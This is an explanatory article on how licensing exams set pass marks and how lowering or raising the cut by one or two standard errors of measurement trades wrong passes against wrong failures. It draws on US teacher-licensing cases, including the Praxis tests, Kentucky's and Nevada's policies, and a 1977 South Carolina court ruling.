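# Moving a Licensing Exam's Pass Mark by One or Two Standard Errors of Measurement

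## How a licensing exam gets its pass mark, and where measurement error enters

A licensing exam is a test that people must pass before they can legally work in an occupation such as medicine, law or teaching. Its purpose is to protect the public from practitioners who lack the knowledge or skill to work safely. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, cite estimates that more than 1,100 US occupations require a licence and that these account for about 30% of the country's workers.

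A licensing exam's pass mark, also called the cut score, is the lowest score that passes. A panel of practitioners recommends it, and the body responsible for the licence decides whether to adopt it unchanged. Some bodies first move it by one or two standard errors of measurement, a measure of how much luck affects one candidate's score. Lowering the mark helps candidates who may have failed through bad luck, while raising it protects the public from candidates who may have passed through good luck. Developers of AI models face a related choice when a test score obliges them to add safeguards, but in their case a high score indicates danger instead of competence.

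### The panel and the recommended cut

Testing specialists distinguish a performance standard, the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose, from a passing score, the point on the score scale that represents it. Cizek takes this distinction from the measurement theorist Michael Kane in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*. Panelists therefore describe a person who just meets the standard before they arrive at a passing score.

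The minimally competent candidate is an imagined person who just meets the standard for safe entry to practice. In British postgraduate medicine, this might be a doctor on their first day as a consultant. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting* (2015) advises panels to describe and discuss the minimum level before they start judging.

The choice of panel members matters because they have interests in the result. Margolis and colleagues point out that experienced practitioners may welcome a high pass mark if it limits competition, while educators may prefer a low one because their programmes look better when students pass. Recently licensed practitioners know best what a newcomer can do. A common recommendation is to include the three groups in equal numbers. The usual advice is to have 10 to 15 people on the panel. ETS, the American testing organisation, repeats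 a warning that a panel of fewer than eight may not be defensible, though even eight can be hard to find in small fields.

Most American licensing bodies then use some version of the Angoff method, named after the psychometrician William Angoff. For each question, each panelist estimates the proportion of minimally competent candidates who would answer correctly. Panelists are told to allow for time pressure and ordinary slips, and many programmes have them sit some of the questions under exam conditions to remind them what it is like. The sum of a panelist's estimates is the score that panelist expects from a minimally competent candidate, and the average of these sums across the panel is the recommended pass mark.

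An invented exam of five questions, with three panelists, shows the arithmetic:

| Question | Panelist A | Panelist B | Panelist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The average sum is 3.5 out of 5, or 70%. No candidate can score 3.5 on five questions, and Cizek advises rounding up, so a candidate would need four right answers to pass. On a 100-question exam, the same percentage would give a recommended cut of 70, the figure used in the examples below.

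Panels usually make their estimates in more than one round. Between rounds, panelists discuss their differences and may see how real candidates did on the questions or what share would fail at the pass mark they are considering. They need this help because the estimates are hard to make. Margolis and colleagues note that panelists who qualified long ago tend to expect too much of a beginner, and that panelists who do not realise how hard candidates prepare may expect too little.

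Most specialists no longer think a better panel could find the correct cut. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, written for ETS, Zieky and Perie say that no "true" cut exists, however good the judges. A panel can be well chosen, well trained and consistent, and its result can be easy or hard to reproduce, but nobody can check that result against an independent fact.

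### Who adopts the cut

The panel only recommends a pass mark. The authority to adopt one lies with a state board, a medical college or, for lawyers in some American states, a court. At NBCRNA, which certifies nurse anesthetists in the United States, the governing body reviews the panel's figure and may adjust it before ratifying it. Many boards always adopt the panel's average. Foley and Owens (2020), in *Integrating Policymakers into the Standard Setting Process*, count that as a policy decision too, because a board remains responsible for work it delegates.

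Psychometricians Foley and Owens also give an example, from an IT certification programme, of the table such a body might see. At the chosen cut of 38 points, 59% of candidates pass. The pass rate would be 72% with a cut of 35 points, two standard errors lower, and 41% with a cut of 41 points, two standard errors higher. Moving the cut three points either way therefore changes the result for a large share of candidates. The table labels its steps only "S.E.", which can stand for several different quantities.

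### Error in a candidate's score

Suppose a candidate could sit many equivalent versions of an exam without learning anything or tiring in between. The scores would still vary. Each version draws different questions from the same field, some of which happen to suit the candidate, and attention and lucky guesses vary from one day to the next. The average over all those sittings is the candidate's true score. The score from the one sitting that actually takes place is the observed score:

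observed score = true score + random error

A candidate's true score is their long-run average on this kind of exam. How well it predicts their work with patients or clients is a separate question. Problems that shift every affected candidate's score in the same direction, such as a mistake in the answer key or a version of the exam that is harder than the others, are not random error, and the formulas below don't account for them.

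Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. It runs from 0, where scores are all luck, to 1, where luck plays no part. Whatever share is left over is error, and this leads directly to the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical size of the random error in one candidate's score:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation (SD) measures the spread of the candidates' observed scores. Suppose an exam has an SD of 10 points and a reliability of 0.91. The variance is the square of the SD, or 100. Differences in true scores account for 91% of the variance, or 91, and error accounts for the remaining 9. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the square root of 9, or 3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a candidate's score would be within 3 points of their true score in about two sittings out of three, and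 within 6 points in about nineteen out of twenty.

A drop in reliability can raise the SEM by a larger percentage. With an SD of 10 points, a drop in reliability from 0.84 to 0.75 raises the SEM from 4 points to 5.

No programme can test the same person dozens of times, so psychometricians estimate reliability indirectly, often by measuring how well the different parts of the exam agree with one another in a single sitting. This estimate accounts for chance in which questions a candidate gets, but not for how the candidate's performance varies from day to day, so an SEM based on it may be too small.

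The SEM of 3 points is also an average over all candidates, strong and weak. For pass/fail decisions, a board needs to know the error among candidates near the cut, since a candidate with a true score of 95 will pass a cut of 70 on any day. The conditional SEM is the SEM at one particular score, here the cut. On a plain count of right answers, it tends to be larger in the middle of the scale than near the top, where candidates get almost everything right and luck has little effect. An exam with an overall SEM of 3 might therefore have a conditional SEM of 3.5 at the cut. Margolis and colleagues recommend using the conditional SEM to gauge how uncertain the decision is, though they concede that a lay board may more easily grasp a statement that the programme is 90% or 95% confident in the accuracy of its pass/fail decisions.

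### Error in the panel's judgment

The panel's number has an uncertainty of its own, which has nothing to do with any candidate's luck. Another panel of equally qualified people would probably have arrived at a somewhat different cut. The standard error of the panel's cut, also called the standard error of judgment, is an estimate of how much such panels would differ:

standard error of the panel's cut = SD of the panelists' individual cuts ÷ √(number of panelists)

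If 16 panelists produce individual cuts with an SD of 4 points, the result is 4 ÷ 4, or 1 point.

On this invented exam, a board that decides to move the cut "by one standard error" could move it by 3 points using the SEM, 3.5 using the conditional SEM, or 1 using the panel's error. Psychometricians disagree about which one a board should use. A longer exam with good questions reduces the SEM. Adding panelists reduces the error in the panel's cut but not the SEM, so candidates' scores would be as uncertain as before.

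The panel formula also tends to give too small a figure. Cizek notes that it holds only for judges drawn at random and independently, and that real panels seldom meet this condition. Organisers pick members by hand, and the members' second-round estimates are no longer independent once they have discussed the questions. Discussion draws the estimates together, which shrinks the SD and makes the panel look more certain, even if another panel would have settled on a different pass mark. The formula also leaves out the choice of questions. When several panels judge the same exam, their cuts can lie further apart than the formula predicts, so the figure from a single panel is best read as a minimum. Margolis and colleagues advise programmes to repeat the exercise with different panels if they have the resources.

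### Wrong passes and wrong failures

Measurement error matters most near the pass mark, where it can change a candidate's result. It can cause a wrong pass, where a candidate whose true score is below the standard passes, or a wrong failure, where a candidate whose true score meets the standard fails. If the standard and the pass mark are both 70, someone with a true score of 68 who scores 71 wrongly passes, and someone with a true score of 72 who scores 69 wrongly fails. A candidate whose true score is exactly at the pass mark passes about half the time.

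A board can estimate how many candidates it wrongly passes or fails, but it cannot identify them, because a score of 71 alone does not show whether a candidate was competent or lucky. According to Margolis and colleagues, wrong passes harm society and wrong failures harm the individual candidate, though wrong failures also harm the public if they leave it with too few practitioners. In medicine, many would regard passing an incompetent doctor as worse than failing a competent one. Moving the pass mark in either direction reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

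Both definitions assume that the recommended cut is correct. If the panel expected too much, some candidates counted as correct failures were fit to practise, and no statistic about candidates' scores will show this.

### Professional guidance on adjusting a cut

American testing programmes rely mainly on the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The current edition was published in 2014, and AERA and NCME were still consulting their members on a revision in 2026. Standard 11.16, which Foley and Owens quote, bases the pass mark on the knowledge and skills that the occupation demands and rules out adjusting it "to control the number or proportion of persons passing the test".

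The rule concerns a board's reasons for moving the cut. It allows a board to lower the cut by 3 points to account for measurement error, since competent candidates may have had a bad day, but forbids the same change if the reason is a shortage of nurses in the state. Margolis and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Jason Millman, who found that cuts on licensing tests often came down where the supply of professionals fell short of demand. They also make the distinction less clear by letting a board compare the expected pass rate with earlier years, since a sudden jump could damage public confidence. The board should still avoid adjusting the cut to reach a pass rate it would like, and must keep the cut within the range of minimal competence.

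Zieky and Perie come closest to endorsing the shift itself. They write that policymakers may adjust a cut to make it less likely that anyone fails, or passes, because of random fluctuations in scores. They advise policymakers to ask first whether it is better to pass a student who deserves to fail or to fail one who deserves to pass, and the managers of the process to then document the rationale for any change. Their primer concerns school tests, where a wrong pass seldom endangers anybody, but accreditors of professional exams also expect documentation. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence, for example, requires programmes to keep on file the reasons for any departure from the panel's result.

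A board also has to know what the panel has already allowed for. Candidates who fail can usually retake the exam, and each new attempt gives a weak candidate another chance to pass by luck, which is one argument for a higher pass mark. But if the panelists were told to take retakes into account, their pass mark may already reflect this, and Margolis and colleagues warn that adjusting it further may then be inappropriate.

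In Britain, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges goes further. It wants examining boards to weigh the consequences of each type of error in light of the exam's purpose, and to set "an explicit policy" that guides any adjustment. Ideally, boards should report both the SEM and the variability among panelists. They also need a policy on borderline candidates, which in high-stakes exams can mean everyone within two or even three SEMs of the pass mark. On the exam with an SEM of 3 and a cut of 70, three SEMs would include every score from 61 to 79.

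The Academy advises boards to decide how to treat outlying panelists before the panel meets, so that nobody is tempted to manipulate the outcome. It also says that if the panel followed due process, there should be no need to revisit the standard afterwards, even when the result is uncomfortable, such as a pass rate of 0%. A shift that a board has written into its policy in advance fits this advice far better than one it chooses after seeing the scores. The Academy leaves the size and direction of the shift to each board.

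## What a shift does to wrong passes and wrong failures

A board that lowers its cut by one standard error of measurement (SEM) prevents some wrong failures and causes some wrong passes. To count them, suppose scores on the invented exam from the previous section follow a bell curve with a mean of 75. The standard deviation is still 10 points, the reliability is 0.91, and the SEM is 3 points. The standard and the recommended cut are both 70. A shift of one SEM gives a cut of 67 or 73, and a shift of two gives 64 or 76. The figures for this exam are original calculations.

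Real exams can be much like it. Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, describe a second-year medical school exam in the United Arab Emirates with a mean of 74.6%, a reliability of 0.91 and a panel cut of 69.1%. Its scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the SEM was about 4.5. They routinely subtracted one SEM from the panel's cut, and 52 of the 73 students passed at the resulting 64.7%.

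### Candidates close to the standard

A candidate whose true score is exactly 70 only just meets the standard and has an even chance of passing with a cut of 70. With a cut of 67, only an error worse than minus 3 points, or one SEM, leads to failure, and the chance of passing rises to 84%. The same calculation for candidates 3 points either side of the standard gives these chances of passing:

| Adopted cut | True score 67 (below standard) | True score 70 (just meets it) | True score 73 (above it) |
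|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (two SEMs lower) | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 67 (one SEM lower) | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 70 (recommended) | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 73 (one SEM higher) | 2% | 16% | 50% |
| 76 (two SEMs higher) | 0.1% | 2% | 16% |

Lowering the cut from 70 to 67 raises the chance of passing by 34 percentage points, both for a candidate who just meets the standard and for a candidate at 67, who falls below it. Lowering it again to 64 adds only 14 points for the competent candidate, who was already likely to pass, but another 34 for the one below standard.

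Harvill (1991), in *Standard Error of Measurement*, applies this method to admission to a school programme for gifted children. If a child needs a true IQ of 130 and the SEM is 6, an entry score of 126 turns away 25% of children whose true IQ is exactly 130, and an entry score of 120 turns away 5%. The calculation covers only children who qualify, so it does not show how many unqualified children the lower score would admit.

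The percentages in the table depend on the SEM near the cut. If the conditional SEM at 70 is 3.5 points instead of 3, a candidate at the standard has an 80% chance of passing with a cut of 67, instead of 84%. The percentages are also calculated for continuous scores, whereas most exams count whole marks and pass anyone who scores exactly the cut.

That last detail matters most on short exams. In *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) simulated multiple-choice exams of up to 300 questions. Candidates exactly at the standard failed about 37% of the time on a 10-question exam and 47% of the time on a 300-question one. Their failure rate was closer to 50% on the longer exam because fewer of them scored exactly the pass mark. For candidates some way from the standard, adding questions reduced errors, but slowly. When the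 standard was knowing half the material, candidates who knew 45% of it still passed a 300-question exam 9% of the time.

Retakes also make wrong passes more likely and wrong failures less likely. With a cut of 70, a candidate with a true score of 67 has a 16% chance of passing one sitting but a 40% chance of passing at least one of three, if the errors are independent and the candidate learns nothing in between. Under the same assumptions, a candidate with a true score of 73 has a 16% chance of failing one sitting and a 0.4% chance of failing all three. Unlimited retakes therefore already give competent candidates much of the benefit of a lower cut, but they also bring delay, extra fees and more wrong passes.

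### All the candidates together

Most candidates are not close to the standard, so the next step is to weight these chances by the number of people at each true score. True scores vary a little less than observed scores, because they contain no luck:

SD of true scores = 10 × √0.91 = 9.54

In a bell curve with a mean of 75 and this standard deviation, 30% of candidates fall below the standard of 70. The other 70% are competent.

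The number of wrong passes comes from going through the true scores below 70 one slice at a time. About 3.1% of candidates have a true score between 67 and 68, for instance, and with a cut of 70 they have roughly a 20% chance of passing. They contribute wrong passes equal to 0.6% of all candidates. Adding up every slice below 70 gives the total. For wrong failures, the sum runs over the true scores from 70 upwards and uses the chance of failing. In symbols, with f(t) for the share of candidates at true score t:

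wrong passes = sum over t < 70 of f(t) × chance that t scores at or above the cut

wrong failures = sum over t ≥ 70 of f(t) × chance that t scores below the cut

The boundary between competent and incompetent stays at 70 in both sums. A shift moves only the cut.

| Adopted cut | Pass rate | Wrong passes | Wrong failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (two SEMs lower) | 86.4% | 16.5% | 0.1% |
| 67 (one SEM lower) | 78.8% | 9.8% | 1.0% |
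| 70 (recommended) | 69.1% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| 73 (one SEM higher) | 57.9% | 0.8% | 12.9% |
| 76 (two SEMs higher) | 46.0% | 0.1% | 24.1% |

All percentages are shares of everyone who sits the exam. At the recommended cut, 8.5% of candidates get the wrong result, even though the pass rate of 69.1% is close to the 70% who are competent. Wrong passes and wrong failures are close to equal in number and nearly cancel out in the pass rate, so a plausible pass rate is poor evidence that the right people passed.

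About four-fifths of those errors fall on candidates whose true scores are within 3 points of the standard, although they make up only 22% of the group. Most wrong passes at the recommended cut therefore go to candidates who narrowly miss the standard. As the cut falls, a larger share goes to candidates further below the standard. A candidate with a true score of 64 has a 2% chance of passing at a cut of 70, but 16% at 67 and 50% at 64.

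### The price of each standard error

Among 1,000 candidates, lowering the cut from 70 to 67 prevents 37 wrong failures and causes 60 wrong passes. Whether a board should accept that exchange depends on how much worse it considers a wrong failure than a wrong pass. Lowering the cut again, from 67 to 64, prevents only 9 more wrong failures, because few remain, and causes 67 more wrong passes.

The same pattern is stronger when the cut rises. Moving it from 70 to 73 prevents 30 wrong passes but causes 82 wrong failures, and moving it from 73 to 76 prevents 7 more wrong passes but causes another 112 wrong failures. Raising the cut on this exam causes more new errors than lowering it because the mean score is 75, so a higher cut falls where scores are most concentrated.

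Moving the cut in either direction increases the total number of errors. The total is 85 per 1,000 at the recommended cut, 108 at 67 and 137 at 73. It reaches about 166 if the cut is lowered by two SEMs and about 241 if it is raised by two. A board that shifts this cut accepts more errors overall to reduce the kind it most wants to avoid.

These errors also affect the public and the candidates differently. With a cut of 70, about one in 18 of those who pass is below standard, compared with one in eight at 67 and almost one in five at 64. With a cut of 76, nearly half of those who fail are competent.

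Zieky and Perie point out that an exam needs a pass mark only if wrong passes and wrong failures both do some harm. If passing unqualified candidates were harmless, for example, the best policy would be to pass everyone.

Rudner (2001), in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, found the same trade-off between the two errors on a simulated 50-question exam with a reliability of 0.92. Lowering the cut by less than half of the exam's average standard error reduced wrong failures from 5.0% to 2.7% of candidates and raised wrong passes from 6.5% to 9.8%. Rudner also tested the original cut with ten added questions that discriminated well at that level, which reduced wrong failures to 3.6% and wrong passes to 4.8%. A shift cannot reduce both errors as these questions did, but someone has to write and test the questions.

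A second test for borderline candidates has a similar effect. *Basic Psychometric Issues In Licensure Testing* (Stoker and Impara, 1995) suggests treating scores within one SEM of the cut as borderline and giving those candidates another test. On the invented exam, the board would have to retest everyone who scored between 67 and 73, or 21% of the group. If it then passed those who reached 70 on the second test, a candidate with a true score of 67 would have a 10% chance of passing overall, down from 16%, and one with a true score of 73 would have a 90% chance, up from 84%.

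### How many candidates sit near the cut

The price of a shift is not a fixed property of the SEM. It depends on how many candidates have scores in the range that the cut crosses. Suppose a stronger group sits the same exam, with a mean of 85 and everything else unchanged. Only 6% of them are below standard. Per 1,000 candidates, the results would be:

| Adopted cut | Wrong passes | Wrong failures |
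|---|---|---|
| 67 | 26 | 4 |
| 70 | 11 | 20 |
| 73 | 2 | 60 |

In this stronger group, lowering the cut by one SEM prevents 16 wrong failures and causes 15 wrong passes, so the total hardly changes. A candidate who scores 69 here is somewhat more likely to be competent but unlucky than to be below standard. The case for lowering a cut is therefore better where nearly everyone is competent. In the first group, total errors rose whether the cut was raised or lowered, but this doesn't hold for every group.

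Park (2022), in *Possibility of using the yes/no Angoff method as a substitute*, reanalysed the 2017 Korean Medical Licensing Examination, which had 3,259 scored candidates, a reliability of 0.926 and an SEM of 1.99 points. The panel's cut would have been 63.5%, far from where most candidates scored and well below the average of about 72%. Lowering it by one SEM to 61.5% would have reduced the failure rate from 9.1% to 6.7%, or by roughly 80 people. On the invented exam with a mean of 75, one SEM reduces the failure rate from 30.9% to 21.2%, about four times as large a change. Park's figures cannot show how many of those 80 people were competent, because nobody knows their true scores.

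Simulations by Pink and colleagues support the same conclusion. When candidates' knowledge was spread evenly from none to complete, an exam needed 24 questions to classify 90% of them correctly and 94 questions to reach 95%. When more candidates were close to the pass mark, it needed 71 questions to reach 90% and barely approached 95% with 300.

Before deciding, a board can plot the error rate against every possible cut for its own exam, as Grabovsky and Wainer (2017) propose in *The Cut-Score Operating Function*. The plot shows where a small move in the cut makes a large difference to the error rate. The tables above give a few points on such curves. A real board would have to estimate the spread of true scores from its own candidates, and the accuracy of its curve would depend on that estimate and on the SEM.

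### Why "95% of scores lie within two SEMs" does not settle the cut

A common argument for a large shift starts from the fact that about 95% of a candidate's scores lie within two SEMs of their true score, or between 64 and 76 if the true score is 70. A board might conclude that anyone who scores 64 could be competent and should pass.

The same fact supports a cut of 76 equally well. A candidate whose true score is just below 70 will also score between 64 and 76 nearly all the time, so a cautious board could say that only a score above 76 rules out a lucky pass. The 95% figure covers luck in both directions, so it is no reason to protect against bad luck instead of good.

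Another problem is that the statement holds for people with a known true score, whereas a board knows a candidate's observed score and wants to know the true score. *SEM-Many-Test-Takers Interval*, an online statistics lesson, demonstrates the statement with a million simulated test takers. The SEM was 5 points, and 94.9% of those with a true score of about 90 scored between 80.2 and 99.8.

Harvill gives the formula for that case. It moves the observed score part of the way towards the group's mean, because a low score is more likely to include bad luck than good:

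estimated true score = mean + reliability × (observed score − mean)

The uncertainty around this estimate is slightly smaller than the SEM:

standard error of the estimate = SEM × √reliability = 3 × √0.91 = 2.86

For the group with a mean of 75, the formulas give the following:

| Observed score | Estimated true score | Share of candidates with this score who are competent |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 65.0 | 4% |
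| 67 | 67.7 | 21% |
| 70 | 70.5 | 56% |
| 73 | 73.2 | 87% |
| 76 | 75.9 | 98% |

Of the candidates who score 64, 96% are not competent. Total errors are lowest when the cut is the score at which a candidate is equally likely to be competent or not. For this group that score is 69.5, half a point below the recommended cut, and adopting it would prevent only about one error per 1,000 candidates. For the stronger group with a mean of 85, it is 68.5. Both figures are based on the assumption that a wrong pass and a wrong failure are equally bad, which a licensing body may well reject.

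People often confuse the two kinds of interval. *The Comedy of Measurement Errors*, an article in a psychology methods journal, reports misinterpretations even in authoritative sources on measurement. The confusion often does little practical harm. Harvill accepts adding and subtracting the SEM around an observed score as an approximation if the test is reliable and the score is not far from the average. This approximation is good enough for explaining a result to a candidate. For example, NBRC's *Accuracy of a Testing Result* (2026), written for people taking the American respiratory care exams, describes the SEM as a guide to the range containing a typical candidate's true score.

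Choosing a cut is a different task, and the 95% level is only a convention. A board that preferred 90% would shift the cut by 1.64 SEMs instead of two and set it at 65 instead of 64, with no new evidence about its candidates or the harm either error does.

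## Lowering the cut to give candidates the benefit of the doubt: teacher licensing in the United States

A board cannot tell from the number of wrong passes and wrong failures which kind of error it should prefer to avoid. Several American states favour the candidate when they license teachers by setting the pass mark below the panel's figure, and some use the standard error of measurement (SEM) to decide how far below.

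### The argument for the candidate

A wrong failure harms a particular person, who has usually spent years and a lot of money on a degree and now cannot take up the job. The harm from a wrong pass is harder to trace. Most wrong passes go to people who narrowly miss the standard, and a teacher one or two points below it may do the job about as well as one just above it. This argument for lowering the cut gets weaker as the cut falls, and it is weaker in medicine, where a wrong pass can lead to deaths.

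The exam is only one of several safeguards. Teachers normally also need a degree and a period of supervised teaching, and a school can turn down a weak applicant, so a candidate who passes by luck still has to get through these other checks. But good grades and a good report from a school do not usually make up for a failed exam, even when a competent candidate fails by bad luck.

Another argument for lowering the cut is that a state uses its power against a person when it bars them from an occupation, so arguably it should have to show that they are unfit. A score just under the cut is weak evidence of that. On the invented exam with a mean of 75, 21% of candidates who scored one SEM below the cut were competent, which would be far too much doubt for a criminal conviction. But a cut low enough to pass them would also pass the other 79%, who were below standard.

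Failing competent candidates also harms the public where schools cannot fill their posts. Retakes should limit this harm, but some candidates never try again. *Nevada's Content and Pedagogy Teacher Licensure Exams* (WestEd, 2025) describes a study of Connecticut candidates between 1995 and 2021 that compared people just either side of the cut, who differed little except in their result. Those who failed their first attempt were about 8% less likely to obtain any teaching certificate. They were 15% less likely to become public school teachers in science, technology, engineering or maths, and 13% less likely to become special education teachers. Failure also seemed to disproportionately deter the candidates who would have raised their pupils' test scores most. The earlier calculation that a competent candidate almost always passes within three attempts is therefore too optimistic, because it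 leaves out people who give up after the first.

### The table ETS gives to states

ETS runs the Praxis tests, which many states require of new teachers. It convenes panels with members from several states and recommends a cut, but each state sets its own, according to ETS's *Technical Manual for the Praxis Tests and Related Assessments* (2024).

ETS's *Multistate Standard-Setting Technical Report for the Praxis Special Education* (2023) covers a test of 110 scored questions for new special education teachers. In December 2022, 29 panelists from 14 states met in two separate panels and applied the Angoff method. One panel's average was 60.61 and the other's was 63.22. ETS averaged the two and rounded up to 62, which is 145 on the 100-to-200 scale that candidates see. Twenty-seven panelists considered the result about right and two considered it too low.

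ETS then gave states this table:

| Cut | Questions right out of 110 | Praxis scale score |
|---|---|---|
| Two conditional SEMs lower | 52 | 132 |
| One conditional SEM lower | 57 | 139 |
| Recommended | 62 | 145 |
| One conditional SEM higher | 68 | 153 |
| Two conditional SEMs higher | 73 | 159 |

The table uses the conditional SEM at the recommended cut, which is 5.23 questions. One conditional SEM below 62 is 56.77, which ETS rounds up to 57. ETS also rounds up when it adds an SEM, so lowering the cut by one conditional SEM moves it five questions, while raising it moves it six.

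The error in the panels' judgment was much smaller, at 1.50 questions for one panel and 1.65 for the other. A state that lowered the cut by 1.5 questions and rounded the same way would set it at 61 instead of 57. ETS asks states to consider both errors.

ETS also tells policymakers to decide whether it is more important to minimise wrong passes or wrong failures. It recommends neither, and says of a state's options that "there is no correct decision". A state may lower or raise the cut to reflect more lenient or more stringent expectations, and the only test of an adjustment is whether it meets the state's needs.

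From this guidance, a board can see that one conditional SEM is five or six questions, but not how many wrong passes or wrong failures moving the cut that far would cause. Such figures are hard to provide for a new test. Tannenbaum (2011) explains in *Setting Standards on The Praxis Series Tests* that Praxis panels meet before candidates have taken the test, because states tend to want a cut in place when testing begins.

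### What states have decided

States that take part in multistate studies usually set cuts close to those the panels recommend. Tannenbaum reports that 26 of these states set cuts for 10 tests in 2009 and 2010, and that their cuts differed from the panels' recommendations by about one scaled point on average. When states had relied on their own panels, the average difference was about five points.

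The Alabama State Board of Education's *Resolution to Modify Praxis Assessment and Score* (2024) adopted the recommended 145 as the state's cut on the special education test from September 2024. The board's *Resolution to Modify Certain Passing Scores as a Precondition for Initial Certification* (2023) had described adopting the multistate figure as its established pattern. In South Dakota, the board paper *2023 State-Designated Test Changes* (2023) reproduced all five scores as a "cut score range" and recommended 145.

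When a state adopts the panels' recommended cuts, pass rates can differ widely from test to test. Officials at the Nevada Department of Education recommended the multistate cuts for many tests. At those cuts, 97% of candidates nationally passed the school psychologist test, but only 44% passed the social studies part of the elementary teachers' test.

In December 2022, Kentucky's Education Professional Standards Board lowered the cuts on Praxis tests to one SEM below the recommended scores as a trial, which it extended a year later, according to the Kentucky Department of Education's *Kentucky Education Professional Standards Board approves assessment options for educators* (2023). On the special education test, one conditional SEM below the recommended cut is 139. Sharon Salsman, a department official, said the change would reduce the number of people who have the abilities needed to teach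 but miss the recommended score. The Kentucky Education Association's *Teacher Licensure Exams Myth vs. Fact* (2025) still lists one SEM below the recommended score as the state's passing score and gives much the same reason.

Arkansas officials justified a one-SEM reduction differently. In *Middle School Science Assessment Update*, Rowland (2020) asked the state board to adopt a cut of 147 on a science test, one SEM below the multistate study's 152. Rowland cited the opinion of Arkansas educators who had reviewed the test and thought 147 appropriate, rather than the chance that candidates fail through bad luck, so the SEM was only a convenient size for a reduction that people wanted anyway.

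In 2018 Mississippi's board lowered the pass mark for secondary maths teachers from 160 to 152 in the hope of filling vacancies, as THE Journal reported in *Mississippi Becomes Latest State to Reduce Cut Score for Math Certification* (2018). The professional *Standards* rule out lowering a pass mark for that purpose, but it is hard to tell a board's reason from the pass mark alone.

A few cuts are higher than usual. The Alabama State Department of Education (2025) lists an "increased" score of 158 on an older biology test for people who used it to enter one alternative route into teaching, while the state's ordinary cut was 150. This would make sense if those applicants had less teacher training, because the state would then rely more on the exam to screen them. *Passing Praxis Scores by State*, a table from the test-preparation company 240 Tutoring, lists a cut of 155 for the District of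 Columbia on a middle school test for which the usual cut is 146.

North Carolina's board considered raising the cut on another teacher licensing test from 38 to 39 and decided against it. This would have lowered the expected pass rate by 3.9 percentage points and affected 856 candidates, according to EdNC's *State Board won't raise the score cutoff for teacher licensure test*. An official told the board that the cut would have to rise to 44 before it had a significant effect on pupils' progress. If that is right, moving the cut by a point or so in either direction matters a great deal to candidates but has very little effect on their pupils, which is also an argument for a small reduction.

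### What one SEM does to pass rates

Nevada's commission on teaching standards had to study its Praxis requirements under a state law, and WestEd calculated for it how many first-time candidates in 2023–24 would have passed with a cut one SEM lower:

| Test | Candidates | Passed at the actual cut | Would pass one SEM lower | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 218 | 73.4% | 85.8% | 27 |
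| Elementary reading and language arts | 226 | 84.5% | 90.3% | 13 |
| Elementary science | 214 | 68.7% | 83.6% | 32 |
| Elementary social studies | 209 | 68.9% | 80.4% | 24 |
| Special education (older test) | 58 | 96.6% | 98.3% | 1 |

A uniform rule like Kentucky's would barely change the failure rate on the special education test, where few candidates score near the cut, but would nearly halve it in elementary science. One advantage of a uniform rule is that a board cannot easily choose the shift test by test to get the pass rates it wants.

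The table does not show how many of the extra passes would go to competent candidates. For maths, if scores follow a bell curve and Nevada's cut is the true standard, roughly 12 of the 27 extra candidates would be competent people who had been unlucky, and roughly 15 would be below standard.

Instead of lowering its cuts, Nevada's commission approved Praxis Bridge in January 2025. This ETS scheme is for candidates who miss the cut by no more than one SEM. For $50, they take a 45-minute online module on their weakest area, then a short check of what they learned. Candidates who score below 80% on the check get hints and can retry as often as necessary. Bridge is far easier to pass than the second test for borderline candidates described earlier, which reduced both kinds of error on the invented exam. It will probably stop so few people that its effect on who gets a licence may be close to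 that of lowering the cut by one SEM.

Massachusetts requires more of candidates in the same position. They can write a three-page analysis of a topic from the school curriculum, which takes about ten hours on average. WestEd reports early findings that teachers who took this route were about as effective as those who retook the ordinary exam, but the sample was small and contained a disproportionate number of teachers on emergency licences.

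### South Carolina's reductions in court

South Carolina lowered its cuts by whole SEMs in 1976, nearly half a century before Kentucky. The U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina ruled on the new cuts in *United States v. State of South Carolina* (1977). The federal government and two teachers' associations had sued over the state's minimum scores on the National Teacher Examinations, a forerunner of the Praxis tests. Those minimum scores excluded far more black candidates than white.

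South Carolina had required a combined score of 975 since 1969, without evidence that this was the right level. It commissioned a study from ETS shortly after another federal court, in *United States v. State of North Carolina* (1975), demanded objective evidence for a minimum score on the same exams. That court later vacated its judgment. ETS recruited 456 teacher educators. Some checked whether the questions matched what the state's colleges taught, and others made Angoff-style estimates for each question.

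These estimates produced a recommended cut for each of 18 teaching fields. The state board then considered the SEM, possible sampling error in the study, the consistency of the panels, the supply of and demand for teachers, and the racial composition of the teaching force. It lowered the cut by one SEM in 2 fields, two SEMs in 12 fields and three SEMs in 4 fields. The cut fell by three SEMs in maths, from 1203 to 1113, and by one SEM in English, from 1069 to 1041.

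Although the new cuts were well below the panel's recommendations, most candidates still faced a higher cut than before, because every new cut except the one for agriculture was above the old 975.

The plaintiffs' constitutional claim failed because they could not prove that the state intended to discriminate. Their other claim came under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment and does not require proof of intent. Once the plaintiffs had shown that the scores disqualified a disproportionate number of black candidates, the state had to justify the scores. This gives some legal support to the idea that the state should bear the burden of proof, but the burden shifts only after plaintiffs have shown an unequal effect. The court also left open whether a state that merely certifies teachers counts as an employer under Title VII.

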